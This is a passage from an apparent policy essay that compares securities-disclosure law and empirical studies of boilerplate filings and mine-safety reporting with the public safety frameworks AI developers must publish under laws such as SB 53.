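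*Slayton v. American Express* (2010) concerned a warning that was almost circular. In May 2001, American Express reported a quarterly loss of $182 million on a portfolio of risky bonds and said it expected total losses for the rest of the year to be "substantially lower" than that. It warned that the market for such bonds might deteriorate, which could cause further losses. In July, it announced another $826 million in losses, about four and a half times the earlier quarterly loss.

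According to the law firm Paul Weiss (2010), the Second Circuit thought the warning was close to boilerplate because investors could learn little more from it than that the portfolio would lose money if it deteriorated. American Express had also used the same language in numerous filings before it received new information about the bonds. That undercut any claim that it had tailored the warning to this forecast, so the warning did not qualify the forecast for the safe harbor.

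American Express still won, under the safe harbor's knowledge test. The court asked whether the executives disbelieved the forecast, knew they had no reasonable basis for it, or knew of undisclosed facts that seriously undermined it. Management had heard that the portfolio would probably deteriorate further, but the investors had no facts showing that anyone expected losses above $182 million or had a motive to deceive shareholders. The court called it a close case. A company that uses a stale warning gets no protection from it, but can still escape liability if its executives made the forecast sincerely.

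In *Harman*, the known problem was with stock in a warehouse. Harman made car electronics, including portable navigation devices. In April 2007 its chief executive told analysts that the company planned to sell 618,000 of the devices in the fiscal year ending in June, and that the plan was "proceeding". Harman had sold 300,000 in the first nine months, including 84,000 in the latest quarter, so it needed to sell 318,000 in the last three months to meet the plan.

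Investors alleged that a design change earlier that year had made the older devices in stock obsolete. Harman had warned about competition and the difficulty of introducing new products, and had mentioned its large inventory, but not that much of it was out of date. It missed the target by more than 200,000 units. By the time an executive predicted further growth in September, Harman had agreed to sell 100,000 devices at $110 below their usual price of $350. The warnings in its new annual report were nearly the same as the previous year's.

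The D.C. Circuit let the suit proceed without deciding whether the investors' allegations were true. Rogers wrote that a warning cannot be meaningful if existing facts make it misleading, and that saying a problem "might" occur is different from saying that it "had". She borrowed an earlier case's example of a hiker who warns his companion about a ditch when he knows the Grand Canyon is a foot away.

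A developer would repeat Harman's alleged mistake if its framework warned that "safeguards may prove less effective than we expect" after its own testers had defeated those safeguards.

### Whether a good warning excuses a lie

Because the company needs only one route, an executive could seemingly announce a goal she knows is impossible, surround it with excellent warnings, and be protected from investor lawsuits by the caution route. The congressional report supports this reading in a passage, quoted by Paul Weiss, that directs courts to look at the warnings and not at the speaker's state of mind. The law review article *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* also argues that the caution route is a complete defense. A student comment, *Adding Meaning to "Meaningful Cautionary Statements"* (2012), argues for a narrower reading that would protect investors.

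The judges in *Slayton* found Congress's instructions hard to follow. They had to decide which risks could realistically have upset the forecast, which is difficult without asking what the company knew. They suggested that Congress might clarify the point, but it has not. The SEC had offered a partial solution in a brief, arguing that cautionary language cannot be meaningful if historical fact makes it misleading. According to Day Pitney's *Second Circuit Court of Appeals Sets Safe Harbor Guidance* (2010), the court accepted this argument.

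The solution removes most of the oddity, because an executive who secretly knows that a goal is doomed usually knows it from something that has already happened, such as a failed test or a canceled budget. A warning that treats that event as a mere possibility will not protect the company. The question remains open for an executive who doesn't intend to try to meet the goal. Harman asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a company's knowledge matters to the caution route, but the Court declined to hear the case in February 2016, according to SCOTUSblog's *Harman International Industries, Inc. v. Arkansas Public Employees Retirement System*.

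### Did companies say more?

The safe harbor was meant to produce more forecasts. In the best-known test of whether it did, Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) compared forecasts from computer hardware, software and pharmaceutical companies before and after the act. The companies issued more earnings and sales forecasts afterward, and the increase was larger among those that had faced a greater risk of being sued. This is what one would expect if fear of litigation had discouraged managers from making forecasts.

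The act covered nearly all listed companies at once, so there was no similar group without the new protection to compare them with. The larger increase among companies at greater risk only partly solves this problem, because those companies may also have had other reasons to talk to investors in the late 1990s, when technology shares were booming and analysts were eager for numbers.

Safety promises also differ greatly from earnings forecasts. An earnings forecast is a number, and within months everyone learns whether it was right. Analysts ask for forecasts and mark down companies that won't give them. Few investors press an AI developer for a safety goal with a deadline, so removing the legal risk might produce fewer new statements about safety than it did about earnings.

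If legal protection encourages companies to speak, court decisions that weaken it should make them say less. After *Asher*, some commentators predicted that companies would issue fewer forecasts. About two years after the decision, a defense lawyer wrote in an article on the Paul Weiss website that fears for the safe harbor "have not been realized". This is one practitioner's impression, not a count of forecasts. Easterbrook had himself warned that undue complexity would lead companies to "shut up", but he based this on reasoning, not data.

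Counting forecasts doesn't show how the warnings affect the people who read them, and courts mostly assume what that effect is. In *Asher*, Baxter's executives had not directed listeners to the written warnings, which the statute requires for spoken forecasts. Easterbrook excused this because the investors relied on the share price, and in an efficient market the price would reflect the warnings as well as the forecasts. That reasoning may fit professional traders, but it is little help in understanding how warnings affect someone who reads a company's promise and takes it at face value.

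A disclaimer can make investors trust a forecast less before any loss occurs, and it can make them feel less entitled to complain after one. *Disclaiming the Future* (Asay and Hales, 2018) examined both possibilities in an experimental study of investors' judgments before and after an economic loss. The distinction is important for policy because a disclaimer that had only the second effect would protect the company without informing anyone.

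An experiment can give people the same forecast with different warnings, which almost never happens in real filings. It cannot reproduce the analysts and fund managers whose trades set the price, or the months that pass between reading a warning and losing money. It also cannot show how companies would rewrite their warnings once they learned which ones worked. These experiments are even further removed from AI frameworks, because the readers who matter most there are regulators, researchers and customers, who are not deciding whether to buy shares.

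### One safety goal written three ways

Suppose a listed developer wants to announce that it will protect its model weights from theft by its own staff. It could write a firm promise:

> By 31 December 2027, no single employee will be able to copy our model weights.

It could write a goal with specific cautions:

> We aim to ensure by 31 December 2027 that no single employee can copy our model weights. Two of our five data centers do not yet have the necessary hardware, and the supplier is three months late. If the delay grows, or if the controls slow research more than our trials suggest, we may miss the date or exempt some research systems.

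Or it could write a goal with generic cautions:

> We aim to ensure by 31 December 2027 that no single employee can copy our model weights. This is a forward-looking statement. Actual results may differ because of technical, commercial, regulatory and other factors.

The company publishes the sentence in its framework in early 2027 and misses the date. The table gives the likely outcome for three states of mind the company might have had when it published. The first three rows cover investor suits under Rule 10b-5. The next three cover SB 53's ban on misleading statements, which exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The last row covers the company's duty under SB 53 to comply with its framework.

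| | Firm promise | Specific cautions | Generic cautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors: leaders believed it, on good evidence | Protected (knowledge route) | Protected (caution and knowledge routes) | Protected (knowledge route) |
| Investors: leaders believed it, but carelessly | Protected (knowledge route) | Protected (knowledge route, and probably caution route) | Protected (knowledge route) |
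| Investors: leaders knew the budget had been cut | Exposed | Exposed, since the cautions hide an existing fact | Exposed |
| SB 53 statement ban: believed it, on good evidence | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| SB 53 statement ban: believed it, but carelessly | Exposed | Less exposed, since readers know the main obstacles | Exposed |
| SB 53 statement ban: knew the budget had been cut | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
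| SB 53 duty to comply: the date passes | Probably a violation | Probably no violation if the company really tried | Probably no violation if the company really tried |

Generic cautions give a company almost no extra protection when investors sue. The knowledge route protects the company in the same circumstances as one that made a firm promise with no cautions. American Express won by this route even though its warning was circular.

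The specific cautions give the company a second defense. It is most valuable when internal emails make the executives look bad, because a judge who accepts the cautions may dismiss the case without considering what the executives knew. But the cautions have to stay accurate. If the supplier cancels the order in June and the company repeats the old text in September, it is in Harman's position. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *Second Circuit Wades Into the PSLRA Safe Harbor* (2010) advised companies to use "specific, robust and dynamic" cautions. Specific cautions also contain statements of present fact, such as the number of data centers without the hardware. The safe harbor does not protect those statements, so a company that gives a wrong number may be worse off than if it had given none.

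A company that carelessly makes a false statement is better protected from its shareholders than from the Attorney General. Under the 1995 act, it is liable only if its leaders knew the statement was false, whereas the good-faith exception covers a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable.

The bottom row of the table gives the strongest reason to avoid the firm promise. SB 53 excuses honest and reasonable statements, but not failure to comply with the framework. A company that made the promise sincerely, worked hard and finished late, in February 2028, would still have departed from its framework unless it had amended the date first. A cautious lawyer would therefore change "will" to "aim to", and readers would lose the clearest of the three sentences.

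### Should AI frameworks have a shield of this kind?

The argument for a safe harbor is that developers will stop giving dates if the law punishes them for missing dates they honestly tried to meet. The increase in forecasts after 1995 suggests that companies respond to this kind of risk. The SEC accepted similar reasoning when it included a safe harbor for targets in its 2024 climate disclosure rule. A safe harbor for plans accompanied by cautionary statements could also add information that frameworks now lack, because developers would have to name the obstacles that might defeat their plans.

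But the 1995 act protects companies only from private lawsuits, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't create any. Copying its safe harbor into those laws would therefore give developers no added protection. Anyone who wants to shield developers from the Attorney General is asking for more than Congress gave listed companies, and would also need to show that public enforcement makes companies disclose less. Congress was worried that class actions had that effect, but those can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while SB 53's penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

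Developers can also already protect themselves by amending their frameworks. In the earlier illustration, a specific promise was worth 10, events forced the company to depart from it with probability 0.3, and an open amendment cost 5. If a shield removed the penalty for every forced departure, the promise would be worth the full 10, but the company would have no reason to spend 5 on announcing a departure. If the shield protected only announced departures, the promise would be worth 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 8.5, the same as when the company could simply amend. On these assumptions, a shield either adds nothing to the right to amend or encourages developers to depart from their promises without announcing it.

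The knowledge route would be the worst part to copy. It protects an executive who never learned that a plan was failing, so a developer would be safer from liability if bad test results did not reach the people who approve its public statements. This is tolerable for revenue forecasts because the actual results come out within months and investors can discount forecasts from a company that has been wrong before. If a developer's safeguards fail, the public may find out through the accident they were supposed to prevent.

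A narrower shield might still be useful for dated goals, where the compliance duty treats an honest delay as harshly as an abandoned plan. It would cover missed dates but not abandoned safeguards. To qualify, a developer would have to name the main obstacles when it set the goal, revise that disclosure when an obstacle arose, and announce the delay before the date passed. The first two conditions, which come from *Asher* and *Harman*, would make it harder to reuse last year's warning. They would also give enforcers more to check, since California's Attorney General would need to know, for example, when a supplier canceled an order, and only the developer's internal records would show that.

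## Text studies of how company filings turn into boilerplate

Court decisions on stale warnings cover only companies that investors sued. Text studies can also cover the many companies that were never sued, because listed companies file their annual reports electronically and researchers can use software to compare each report with the previous year's and with other companies' reports. Several of these studies cover the years around 2005, when the SEC began requiring annual reports to list risk factors, which many companies already did by choice. SB 53 similarly required frameworks that some developers were already publishing voluntarily.

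### How software compares two texts

One common measure is cosine similarity. A program counts how often each word occurs in each text, multiplies the two counts for every word, and adds up the products. It then divides the total by the size of each text's list of counts, which is the square root of the sum of the squared counts. If *a* and *b* are the counts of a word in the two texts,

similarity = Σ*ab* ÷ (√Σ*a*² × √Σ*b*²).

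The result is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no words in common.

Suppose a framework contains the sentence "We will pause training if safeguards are inadequate", and the next version replaces "will" with "may". Each sentence has eight different words, seven of which appear in both. The products add up to 7 and each list has size √8, so the similarity is 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875. The sentences are nearly identical by this measure, even though the company no longer promises to pause training.

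Suppose the company keeps the promise but rewords it as "If our protections prove insufficient, training stops." This sentence has seven words and shares only "if" and "training" with the original, so the similarity is 2 ÷ √(8 × 7), or about 0.27. Cosine similarity also ignores word order, so "The safety team may overrule the product team" and "The product team may overrule the safety team" have a similarity of 1.

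Changing one word affects the similarity score even less in a full document. If a company changes only one "will" to "may" in a 10,000-word framework, the new version's similarity to the old one stays above 0.999.

*The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) used three other measures that are relevant to safety commitments. The table applies each measure to the change from "will" to "may".

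| Measure | How the program calculates it | Result for the eight-word sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Overlap in word counts between two versions | 0.875 |
| Stickiness | Share of words in sentences that repeat at least eight consecutive words from the company's previous report | The sentence counts as new |
| Specificity | Number of names, places, organizations, amounts of money, percentages, dates and times per 1,000 words | Zero before and after |
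| Boilerplate | Share of words in sentences with a four-word phrase that at least 75% of companies used that year | Depends on what other companies wrote |

Stickiness works here only because the sentence is so short. If it continued with "in the judgment of the board's safety committee", the edit would leave the eight words from "pause" to "in the" unchanged, and the program would count all 16 words as repeated. Specificity has a different weakness. A sentence can include details such as a place and a date without committing the company to anything, as in "Our board discussed safety in San Francisco on 4 May 2026".

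Text-analysis programs often discard very common words first. When Dyer and colleagues sorted annual reports by topic, they excluded words such as "will", "may" and "shall" as too common. This does little harm in a study of which subjects companies discuss. But if someone processed AI frameworks the same way, the promise to pause and the version that abandons it would have a similarity of exactly 1.

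Someone who monitors frameworks should therefore use a word-by-word comparison that marks every insertion and deletion. This is more reliable than ranking revisions by similarity and reading only the ones that changed most, which would pick out a harmless reorganization and miss a deleted promise. It is especially reliable with an alert for numbers, dates, and words such as "will", "must", "not" and "unless". Few enough developers publish frameworks that a person could read every changed sentence.

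A developer could still hide the change by rewriting the whole document at the same time, since a word-by-word comparison would then mark nearly everything as changed. The monitor could instead keep a list of the developer's commitments and look for each one in the new version. *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* (Lyle, Riedl and Siano, 2021) took a similar approach to annual reports by identifying each risk factor that a company had added or deleted. The changelog that the EU code requires should save some of this work if the developer describes its changes fully.

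### Longer reports that change less

Every annual report includes a section called management's discussion and analysis, in which executives explain the company's results and financial condition. In *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms’ Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications*, Brown and Tucker (2011) used cosine similarity to measure how much companies changed this section each year from 1997 to 2006. Companies that had gone through larger economic changes rewrote more of it, as the SEC intended. But over the decade, companies made smaller changes to the section each year, even as it grew longer.

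Share prices moved more when a company filed a report with a more heavily modified discussion, but this relationship also weakened over the period. Financial analysts' revisions to their earnings forecasts were unrelated to the amount of modification. Brown and Tucker conclude that investors used the discussion but analysts did not, and that it had probably become less useful.

Dyer and colleagues studied the full text of 75,991 annual reports from 10,452 companies between 1996 and 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000. The amounts of boilerplate and of text repeated from the previous year both roughly tripled, while specificity declined. The trends persisted when the researchers followed a constant set of companies and when they controlled for characteristics such as size, debt, losses and number of business lines.

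To find out what companies were adding, the researchers used software that sorted the text into 150 topics by grouping words that often occur together. Three topics grew far more than the rest, and each corresponds to a new requirement. The median report gained about 4,300 words on fair value (estimates of what assets would sell for) and related write-downs, 2,200 on internal financial controls, and 2,100 on risk factors. No other topic grew by as many as 600 words. Accounting standard-setters issued 44 pronouncements between 1996 and 2009, but only the one on fair value seems to explain much of the additional text.

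Dyer and colleagues attribute virtually all of the growth to these three topics. Their figures leave some doubt about this, because the three increases add up to about 8,600 words, while the median report grew by about 27,000. Medians for separate topics need not add up to the median for the whole report, since a typical company may say nothing on a topic that others discuss at length, but the gap is large. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, also warns against drawing strong conclusions from any single finding in the study.

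The timing is better evidence that the rules mattered. Text on risk factors increased gradually until 2004 and then jumped in 2005, when the requirement took effect. Dyer and colleagues also checked 16,038 annual reports from foreign companies, which the American rules on risk factors and internal controls did not cover. Those reports contained almost no text on either topic, before or after the American rules changed. The foreign companies may differ in other ways, but worldwide business conditions can't easily explain the American jump.

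Passages on risk factors were unusually repetitive and vague. About 86% of their words were in sentences that repeated part of the previous year's report, and they contained about 14 specific terms per 1,000 words, compared with 51 for the median report as a whole. Their boilerplate share was 29%, only moderately above the 23% for text unrelated to compliance. Judging by four-word phrases, companies copied more from their own earlier reports than from one another, but this measure would not detect risks that a lawyer borrowed from a competitor and reworded.

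### What changed wording predicts

If most companies reuse last year's text, a change may mean something has happened. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) tested this on the complete history of regular quarterly and annual filings by American companies. It simulated an investor who bought shares in companies whose reports had hardly changed and bet against those whose reports had changed. The best version of this strategy earned 1.88% a month, or more than 22% a year, beyond what standard models of investment risk predict.

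Changes to annual reports also predicted companies' later earnings, profitability, news announcements and bankruptcies. But share prices did not react when companies filed the changed reports. Cohen and colleagues infer that investors were not paying attention, although anyone could have compared the old and new reports.

This seems to conflict with Brown and Tucker, who found a reaction when companies filed, but both studies could be right. Brown and Tucker related changes in one section to the size of price movements, whether up or down, and found that the relationship was weakening by 2006. *Lazy Prices* covers entire reports over a longer period and concerns whether prices fell when the changes signaled bad news. Investors may notice that a report has changed without working out that the change is bad news.

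A small revision to an AI framework may therefore contain important news that nobody notices for months, so watching for revisions could be worthwhile even if each one comes with a bland justification. But the study measured companies' financial prospects, which a weaker safety promise may improve, so there's no reason to expect a developer's share price to fall in the same way.

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, measured the detail in companies' risk factors by counting names, dates, amounts and similar terms, much as Dyer and colleagues later did for whole reports. Markets reacted more strongly to specific risk factors, and analysts could better assess the risk of companies that provided them. This fits the reasoning of courts that dismissed suits over vague statements on the ground that investors pay little attention to them. But the companies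 chose how specific to be, and a company that understands its risks well may both write in more detail and be easier for analysts to judge. A regulator that forced a poorly run company to add names and dates might not get the same benefit.

### From voluntary to compulsory risk factors

Before 2005, companies had to list risk factors when they sold securities to the public, but not in their annual reports. The safe harbor of 1995 gave them a reason to include some anyway, because a company that published meaningful warnings could use them to defend its forecasts. In 2005, the SEC required the list in a new section of the annual report, Item 1A. Nelson and Pritchard (2016), in *Carrot or Stick?*, compared the risk factors companies disclosed in annual reports when doing so was voluntary with those they disclosed once it was mandatory.

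*Carrot or Stick?*, by Nelson and Pritchard, found that while disclosure was voluntary, companies at greater risk of being sued listed more risk factors, updated the wording more from year to year, and wrote more readably than companies at lower risk. The two groups converged after disclosure became mandatory because the lower-risk companies improved their disclosures, according to the study's abstract. Nelson and Pritchard conclude that for some firms voluntary disclosure is no substitute for a mandate.

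The mandate also removed a useful signal. Under the voluntary regime, according to Nelson and Pritchard, companies at high risk of litigation wrote risk factors that were significantly more informative about how risky they were, but under the mandate they did not. Outsiders can no longer learn anything from a company's decision to disclose once every company has to.

Dyer and colleagues' results on the same mandate are less encouraging. They sorted companies into fifths by how much their share prices fluctuated. The most volatile fifth already had substantial risk disclosures before 2005 and added relatively little. The least volatile fifth added a great deal, and its text was more repetitive, harder to read and less specific than that of the most volatile fifth.

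These findings are compatible. Nelson and Pritchard sorted companies by their chance of being sued, whereas Dyer and colleagues sorted them by the volatility of their shares. A company can improve on its own earlier disclosure and still write worse than a company with more to disclose. If AI frameworks follow the same pattern, SB 53 will do most to improve the documents of developers that had published little, but those documents will still be weaker than those other developers had written voluntarily. Many of the low-risk companies under the 2005 mandate had little to report, but an AI developer with little to say about catastrophic risk may still be dangerous.

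*The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (Campbell et al., 2014) suggests that the new compulsory risk factors were informative on average. Campbell and colleagues tried to separate new information from what investors already expected companies to disclose. They acknowledge that some companies may have just moved existing warnings from management's discussion into the new section.

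Compulsory disclosures may become less informative as they age. In *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019) noted that the SEC was concerned about the quality of risk factors, while most academic studies were favorable. Most of those studies used data from before the 2008 financial crisis, so the paper compared market reactions to risk factors before and after the crisis and found that they had weakened. Companies were under the mandate in both periods, so this is evidence about how reactions to mandated disclosure change over time, not about the switch from voluntary to compulsory disclosure. The reactions may also have weakened because the crisis itself taught investors about risks they had previously learned about from filings.

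The mandate could also have encouraged companies to make bolder forecasts, since a company that has to publish warnings anyway might use them to protect optimistic statements under the safe harbor. HKUST (2022), summarizing research by its own accounting scholars, describes the worry that companies would treat the mandate as a "license to lie". The ruling in *Harman* against warnings that disguise existing problems limits this use of warnings in court.

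### Why companies repeat themselves

The jump in 2005 and its absence abroad show that mandates add repetitive text, but companies also have other reasons to repeat themselves.

Fear of litigation is one of them. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2007), an earlier study of the voluntary period, found that companies added cautionary language when their risk of being sued increased but didn't remove it when the risk fell. This would make reports longer over time even without a mandate. A company's lawyers have reason to keep old warnings, because deleting one has almost no benefit and an investor could cite the deletion if the danger later materialized. The data vendor S&P Global found that the average risk factor section had almost tripled in length since 2006, to more than 11,000 words, while other sections had stayed about the same length. It thinks companies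 add new risks to the section as they arise, which would fit this explanation.

Companies also repeat themselves because some facts don't change. A typical risk factor in Dyer and colleagues' sample warns that the company depends on its executives and skilled staff, who would be hard to replace. That may remain true for years, and rephrasing it every year would only make real changes harder to find. Brown and Tucker found that companies rewrote more after larger economic changes, which suggests that much of the repetition is harmless repetition of facts that hadn't changed. But stable facts can't easily explain why companies made fewer and fewer changes between 1997 and 2006, a decade that included a boom and a crash in technology shares.

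The same distinction applies to AI frameworks. Unchanged text is unremarkable if the developer has released no new model and learned nothing new about its safeguards, but an unchanged description of the dangers needs an explanation if the developer has since trained a much more capable model. Outsiders could compare the dates of revisions with the dates of new models and reported incidents, roughly as Brown and Tucker compared changes in text with changes in the business. Companies have more opportunities to pad annual reports than frameworks, because a framework can stay the same after its yearly review.

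Fear of private lawsuits should affect frameworks less than annual reports, but that difference may not last for a publicly traded developer. Its lawyers will probably review both documents together, and they could copy any warning that helps the company in one into the other.

### Attempts to make disclosure less generic

In August 2020 the SEC amended the rule on risk factors. Companies must now group their risks under headings and put generic ones at the end under the caption "General Risk Factors". If the section is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages. Companies must also now discuss "material" risks instead of the "most significant" ones.

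These changes make a long list easier to use but give companies little reason to shorten it. A company with 40 pages of risk factors can keep them all and add two more pages. Replacing "most significant" with "material" might even lengthen some lists, since a company can have many material risks but only a few that are most significant. The caption for generic risks, however, makes a company either explain how a risk applies to it or acknowledge that the risk could apply to anyone. A similar rule for AI frameworks could make developers list their commitments separately from general remarks about safety. A developer that changed "will" to "may" in a commitment would then have to move that sentence to the general remarks.

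Dyer and colleagues recorded one clear case of disclosure getting shorter. The median length of disclosure on internal controls peaked at about 3,900 words in 2006 and fell to about 2,100 after a new auditing standard took effect in late 2007. Among other changes, the standard let auditors combine two reports previously issued separately. Companies evidently cut repetitive text when a rule removed the need for it. The rule on risk factors has no comparable duplication to remove, so a general request for brevity might shorten that section much less.

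The part of a securities filing most like an AI framework is the description of cybersecurity risk management required by Item 106 of Regulation S-K. The SEC adopted Item 106 in 2023, alongside the rule on reporting cyber incidents. Each year a company must describe its processes, if any, for assessing and managing material cyber risks, whether it uses outside assessors, how its board oversees these risks, and which managers are responsible for them. Like SB 53, Item 106 does not set a minimum level of security.

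Most companies published their first description in early 2024 and have now published three, which is a short record for measuring drift. Their security arrangements may also not have changed much. Many large companies refer to the same cybersecurity framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that SolarWinds had cited. Software that looks for shared phrases could classify those references as boilerplate, although an outside standard makes a claim easier to check. Shared wording about AI safety could be useful for the same reason if it referred to a common test or threshold, but it would tell readers little if every developer only promised "appropriate" safeguards.

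Under the "comply or explain" approach, British listed companies must follow the provisions of a corporate governance code or explain why they have not. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) examined 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance increased over the period, but companies that departed from the code often gave standard explanations with very little information for investors.

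SB 53's requirement to justify a material modification could also produce boilerplate. A developer that deletes its promise to pause if a model crosses a certain threshold might write that it had "updated the framework to reflect our evolving understanding of risk". The statute does not specify what a justification must contain, so it's unclear whether that sentence would be enough. Since 2018 the British code has asked companies that depart from it to explain the background, give a clear rationale and describe the effect of their choice. If the departure is temporary, they should also say when they expect to comply. A developer following that model would have to say which promise it had dropped and why, and what would now happen if a model crossed the old threshold.

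The SEC is reconsidering its disclosure rules. In January 2026 its chairman, Paul Atkins, invited comments on all of Regulation S-K, which includes the rules on risk factors and cyber risk management. As part of this review, financial trade associations asked the SEC in April to rescind or narrow the cyber rules. The text studies support part of the case for cutting back, since companies with little to report produced the most generic text. Dyer and colleagues suggest stronger materiality cutoffs for such companies. They also suggest linking each year's report to the previous one so that readers could find the changes without rereading everything else.

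Rescinding a mandate might not undo its effects, however. Companies didn't remove cautionary language when their risk of lawsuits fell, so many would probably keep their long lists of risk factors. The companies most likely to stop disclosing are those that disclosed little before 2005, and Nelson and Pritchard found that these were the ones whose disclosures the mandate had improved.

### How large companies describe AI risk

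No securities rule is specifically about AI risk, so companies report it mainly under the general rule on risk factors. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 30,000 annual reports and found that the share mentioning AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. The companies mostly discussed legal and competitive risks, as one would expect under the investor-based test of materiality, since lawsuits and competitors threaten the company itself. Many disclosures were generic or gave few details about mitigation.

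Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched more widely. In early 2026, they collected 539 documents, including websites and policy documents as well as annual reports, from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. A language model identified passages that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and people checked the result for every company and risk. An acknowledgment counted even if the company described no response to the risk.

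By this undemanding standard, 32% of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. The estimate for the largest 1,000 is 62%, plus or minus about eight percentage points. Five risks, including discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy, made up more than half of all acknowledgments. Almost no companies mentioned dangerous capabilities, which experts in a companion survey had rated among the most severe risks. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

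A company may manage a risk without mentioning it in public, so these figures don't measure how safe the companies are. Saeri and colleagues also sampled only companies that were listed in December 2025, which left out several of the leading AI developers. (Anthropic and SpaceX have since had to write their own risk factors.) But the results show omissions that no comparison of wording would find. Two successive reports can have a similarity of 1 and include a fair number of names and dates while both leave out the most serious danger.

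The American AI laws provide a fixed list of topics, which makes omissions easier to find. Saeri and colleagues recommend that companies report on a standard set of AI risks, add risks specific to their industry and their role in AI, and state which mitigation addresses each. In that format, a developer that deleted its promise to pause training would have to name another safeguard for the risk the pause addressed or leave that entry blank.

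## Before-and-after studies of whether disclosure changes conduct

More informative filings help a miner or a factory's neighbors only if the company also behaves differently. But companies change their behavior for many reasons, including new equipment, recessions and public anger after an accident. To isolate the effect of a disclosure rule, researchers look for one that covered some companies but not similar ones. They also prefer records of conduct kept by someone other than the company.

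### How difference-in-differences works

Suppose a law makes listed trucking companies publish their accident records. Before the law, listed companies had 50 accidents a year per 1,000 trucks and private companies had 60. Two years later the figures are 40 and 54. Listed companies improved by 10, but private companies, which the law doesn't cover, improved by 6, perhaps because better brakes had come onto the market. The estimated effect of the law is the difference between the two changes:

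(40 − 50) − (54 − 60) = −4 accidents per 1,000 trucks.

The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes they would have followed parallel trends without the law. Researchers cannot observe this directly, so they check whether the groups moved together in earlier years. The estimate will also be wrong if the law affects the comparison group. For example, if listed companies sell their most dangerous trucks to private ones, the law will appear to reduce accidents even though they have only shifted to private companies.

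### Mine safety records in SEC filings

After the explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine in April 2010, Senator Jay Rockefeller added a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about financial regulation. The section requires registrants that own American mines to list serious safety citations, proposed fines, deaths and certain legal actions in their periodic reports. They must also file a Form 8-K within four business days of receiving an "imminent danger order", which a federal inspector issues to clear miners from an area. This duty has no materiality threshold and is triggered by the inspector's order, so a company can't avoid filing by interpreting a word narrowly, as companies did with waivers of their ethics codes.

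The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration had published these records on its website since 2000, typically within a day of an inspection, but it was hard to tell which listed company owned a mine. For example, Berkshire Hathaway partly owned the Jim Bridger coal mine in Wyoming through a chain of subsidiaries. The new filings combined the records for each owner and put them where investors and journalists already looked.

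*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) used this duplication to isolate the effect of the filing itself. The working paper, later published as a 2017 journal article, compares about 2,700 mines owned by registrants with about 23,500 owned by others, from 2002 to 2013. After the duty took effect, citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% at the registrants' mines relative to the others.

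Injuries that killed or permanently disabled a worker, or kept one away from work for at least a week, fell by about 13%. The registrants' mines averaged 1.45 such injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is roughly a year's work for 100 full-time employees. The reduction therefore amounts to about one fewer serious injury every five years for every 100 employees.

The improvement came with a cost. Registrants' coal mines produced 7.1% less coal per hour of work, relative to the other coal mines. Christensen and colleagues assume that labor costs about an eighth of revenue, so they put the extra cost at 0.9% of revenue. (The paper's abstract and Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* give 0.9% as the fall in productivity itself, which doesn't match the calculation.)

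Minor citations fell along with serious ones, which suggests that inspectors didn't go easier on companies by simply downgrading serious citations to minor ones once the serious ones had to appear in SEC filings. Registrants became slightly more likely to close mines with very high injury rates, but no more likely to sell their worst mines to private owners.

The disaster that prompted the law is a more serious rival explanation. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* found that in the second year after a mine disaster, accident rates at other mines in the same state fell by 18% to 80% and productivity fell by 11%. Christensen and colleagues attribute the same pattern to disclosure. Their comparison removes the disaster's effect only if registrants and private owners reacted to it equally. As a check, they looked at a 2006 safety law that followed an earlier disaster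 and applied to every mine, and found that the two groups had responded alike. This result is reassuring, but it comes from a single episode. Massey's shareholders also sued after the 2010 explosion, which may have frightened the boards of other listed companies more than it frightened private owners.

Gilje and Wittry, in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that safety in coal mines deteriorates dramatically when listed companies own them. A filing duty could reduce injuries at listed companies' mines and still leave them more dangerous than private ones, so this finding doesn't contradict the mine-safety study. Gilje and Wittry's evidence is consistent with managers knowing things about their mines that shareholders don't, a problem disclosure might ease. But neither they nor the researchers who studied disasters repeated the mine-safety study's test of the filing duty.

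### Why the filings mattered

Christensen and colleagues looked for an explanation in share prices. In the two days after a company filed an 8-K about an imminent danger order, its share price fell by 0.41% on average, after adjusting for the market, though the result was only weakly statistically significant. The average fall was about 2% after a company's first such filing. Before the law, when the orders appeared only on the government website, they had no detectable effect on share prices.

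Even a 0.41% fall in share price costs the shareholders of a $10 billion company $41 million. By comparison, the government proposed about $152 million in fines for the entire mining industry in 2011.

Mutual funds also cut their holdings more after an order disclosed in an 8-K than after one posted only on the website. Funds that advertise socially responsible investing reacted most strongly, but they owned only about 0.3% of the average company's shares. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the funds' sales were probably too small to explain the price movements.

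About three-quarters of the registrants never filed one of these 8-Ks, so if the market disciplined them, it did so mostly through fear of having to file one. Executives may instead have paid more attention to safety once they had to certify reports containing the records, or they may have been ashamed to see the records there. The study can't separate these explanations. It also measures only the effect of adding an SEC filing to a record that a government agency has already compiled, which may be quite different from the effect of publishing a document where no such record exists.

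### Emissions reports

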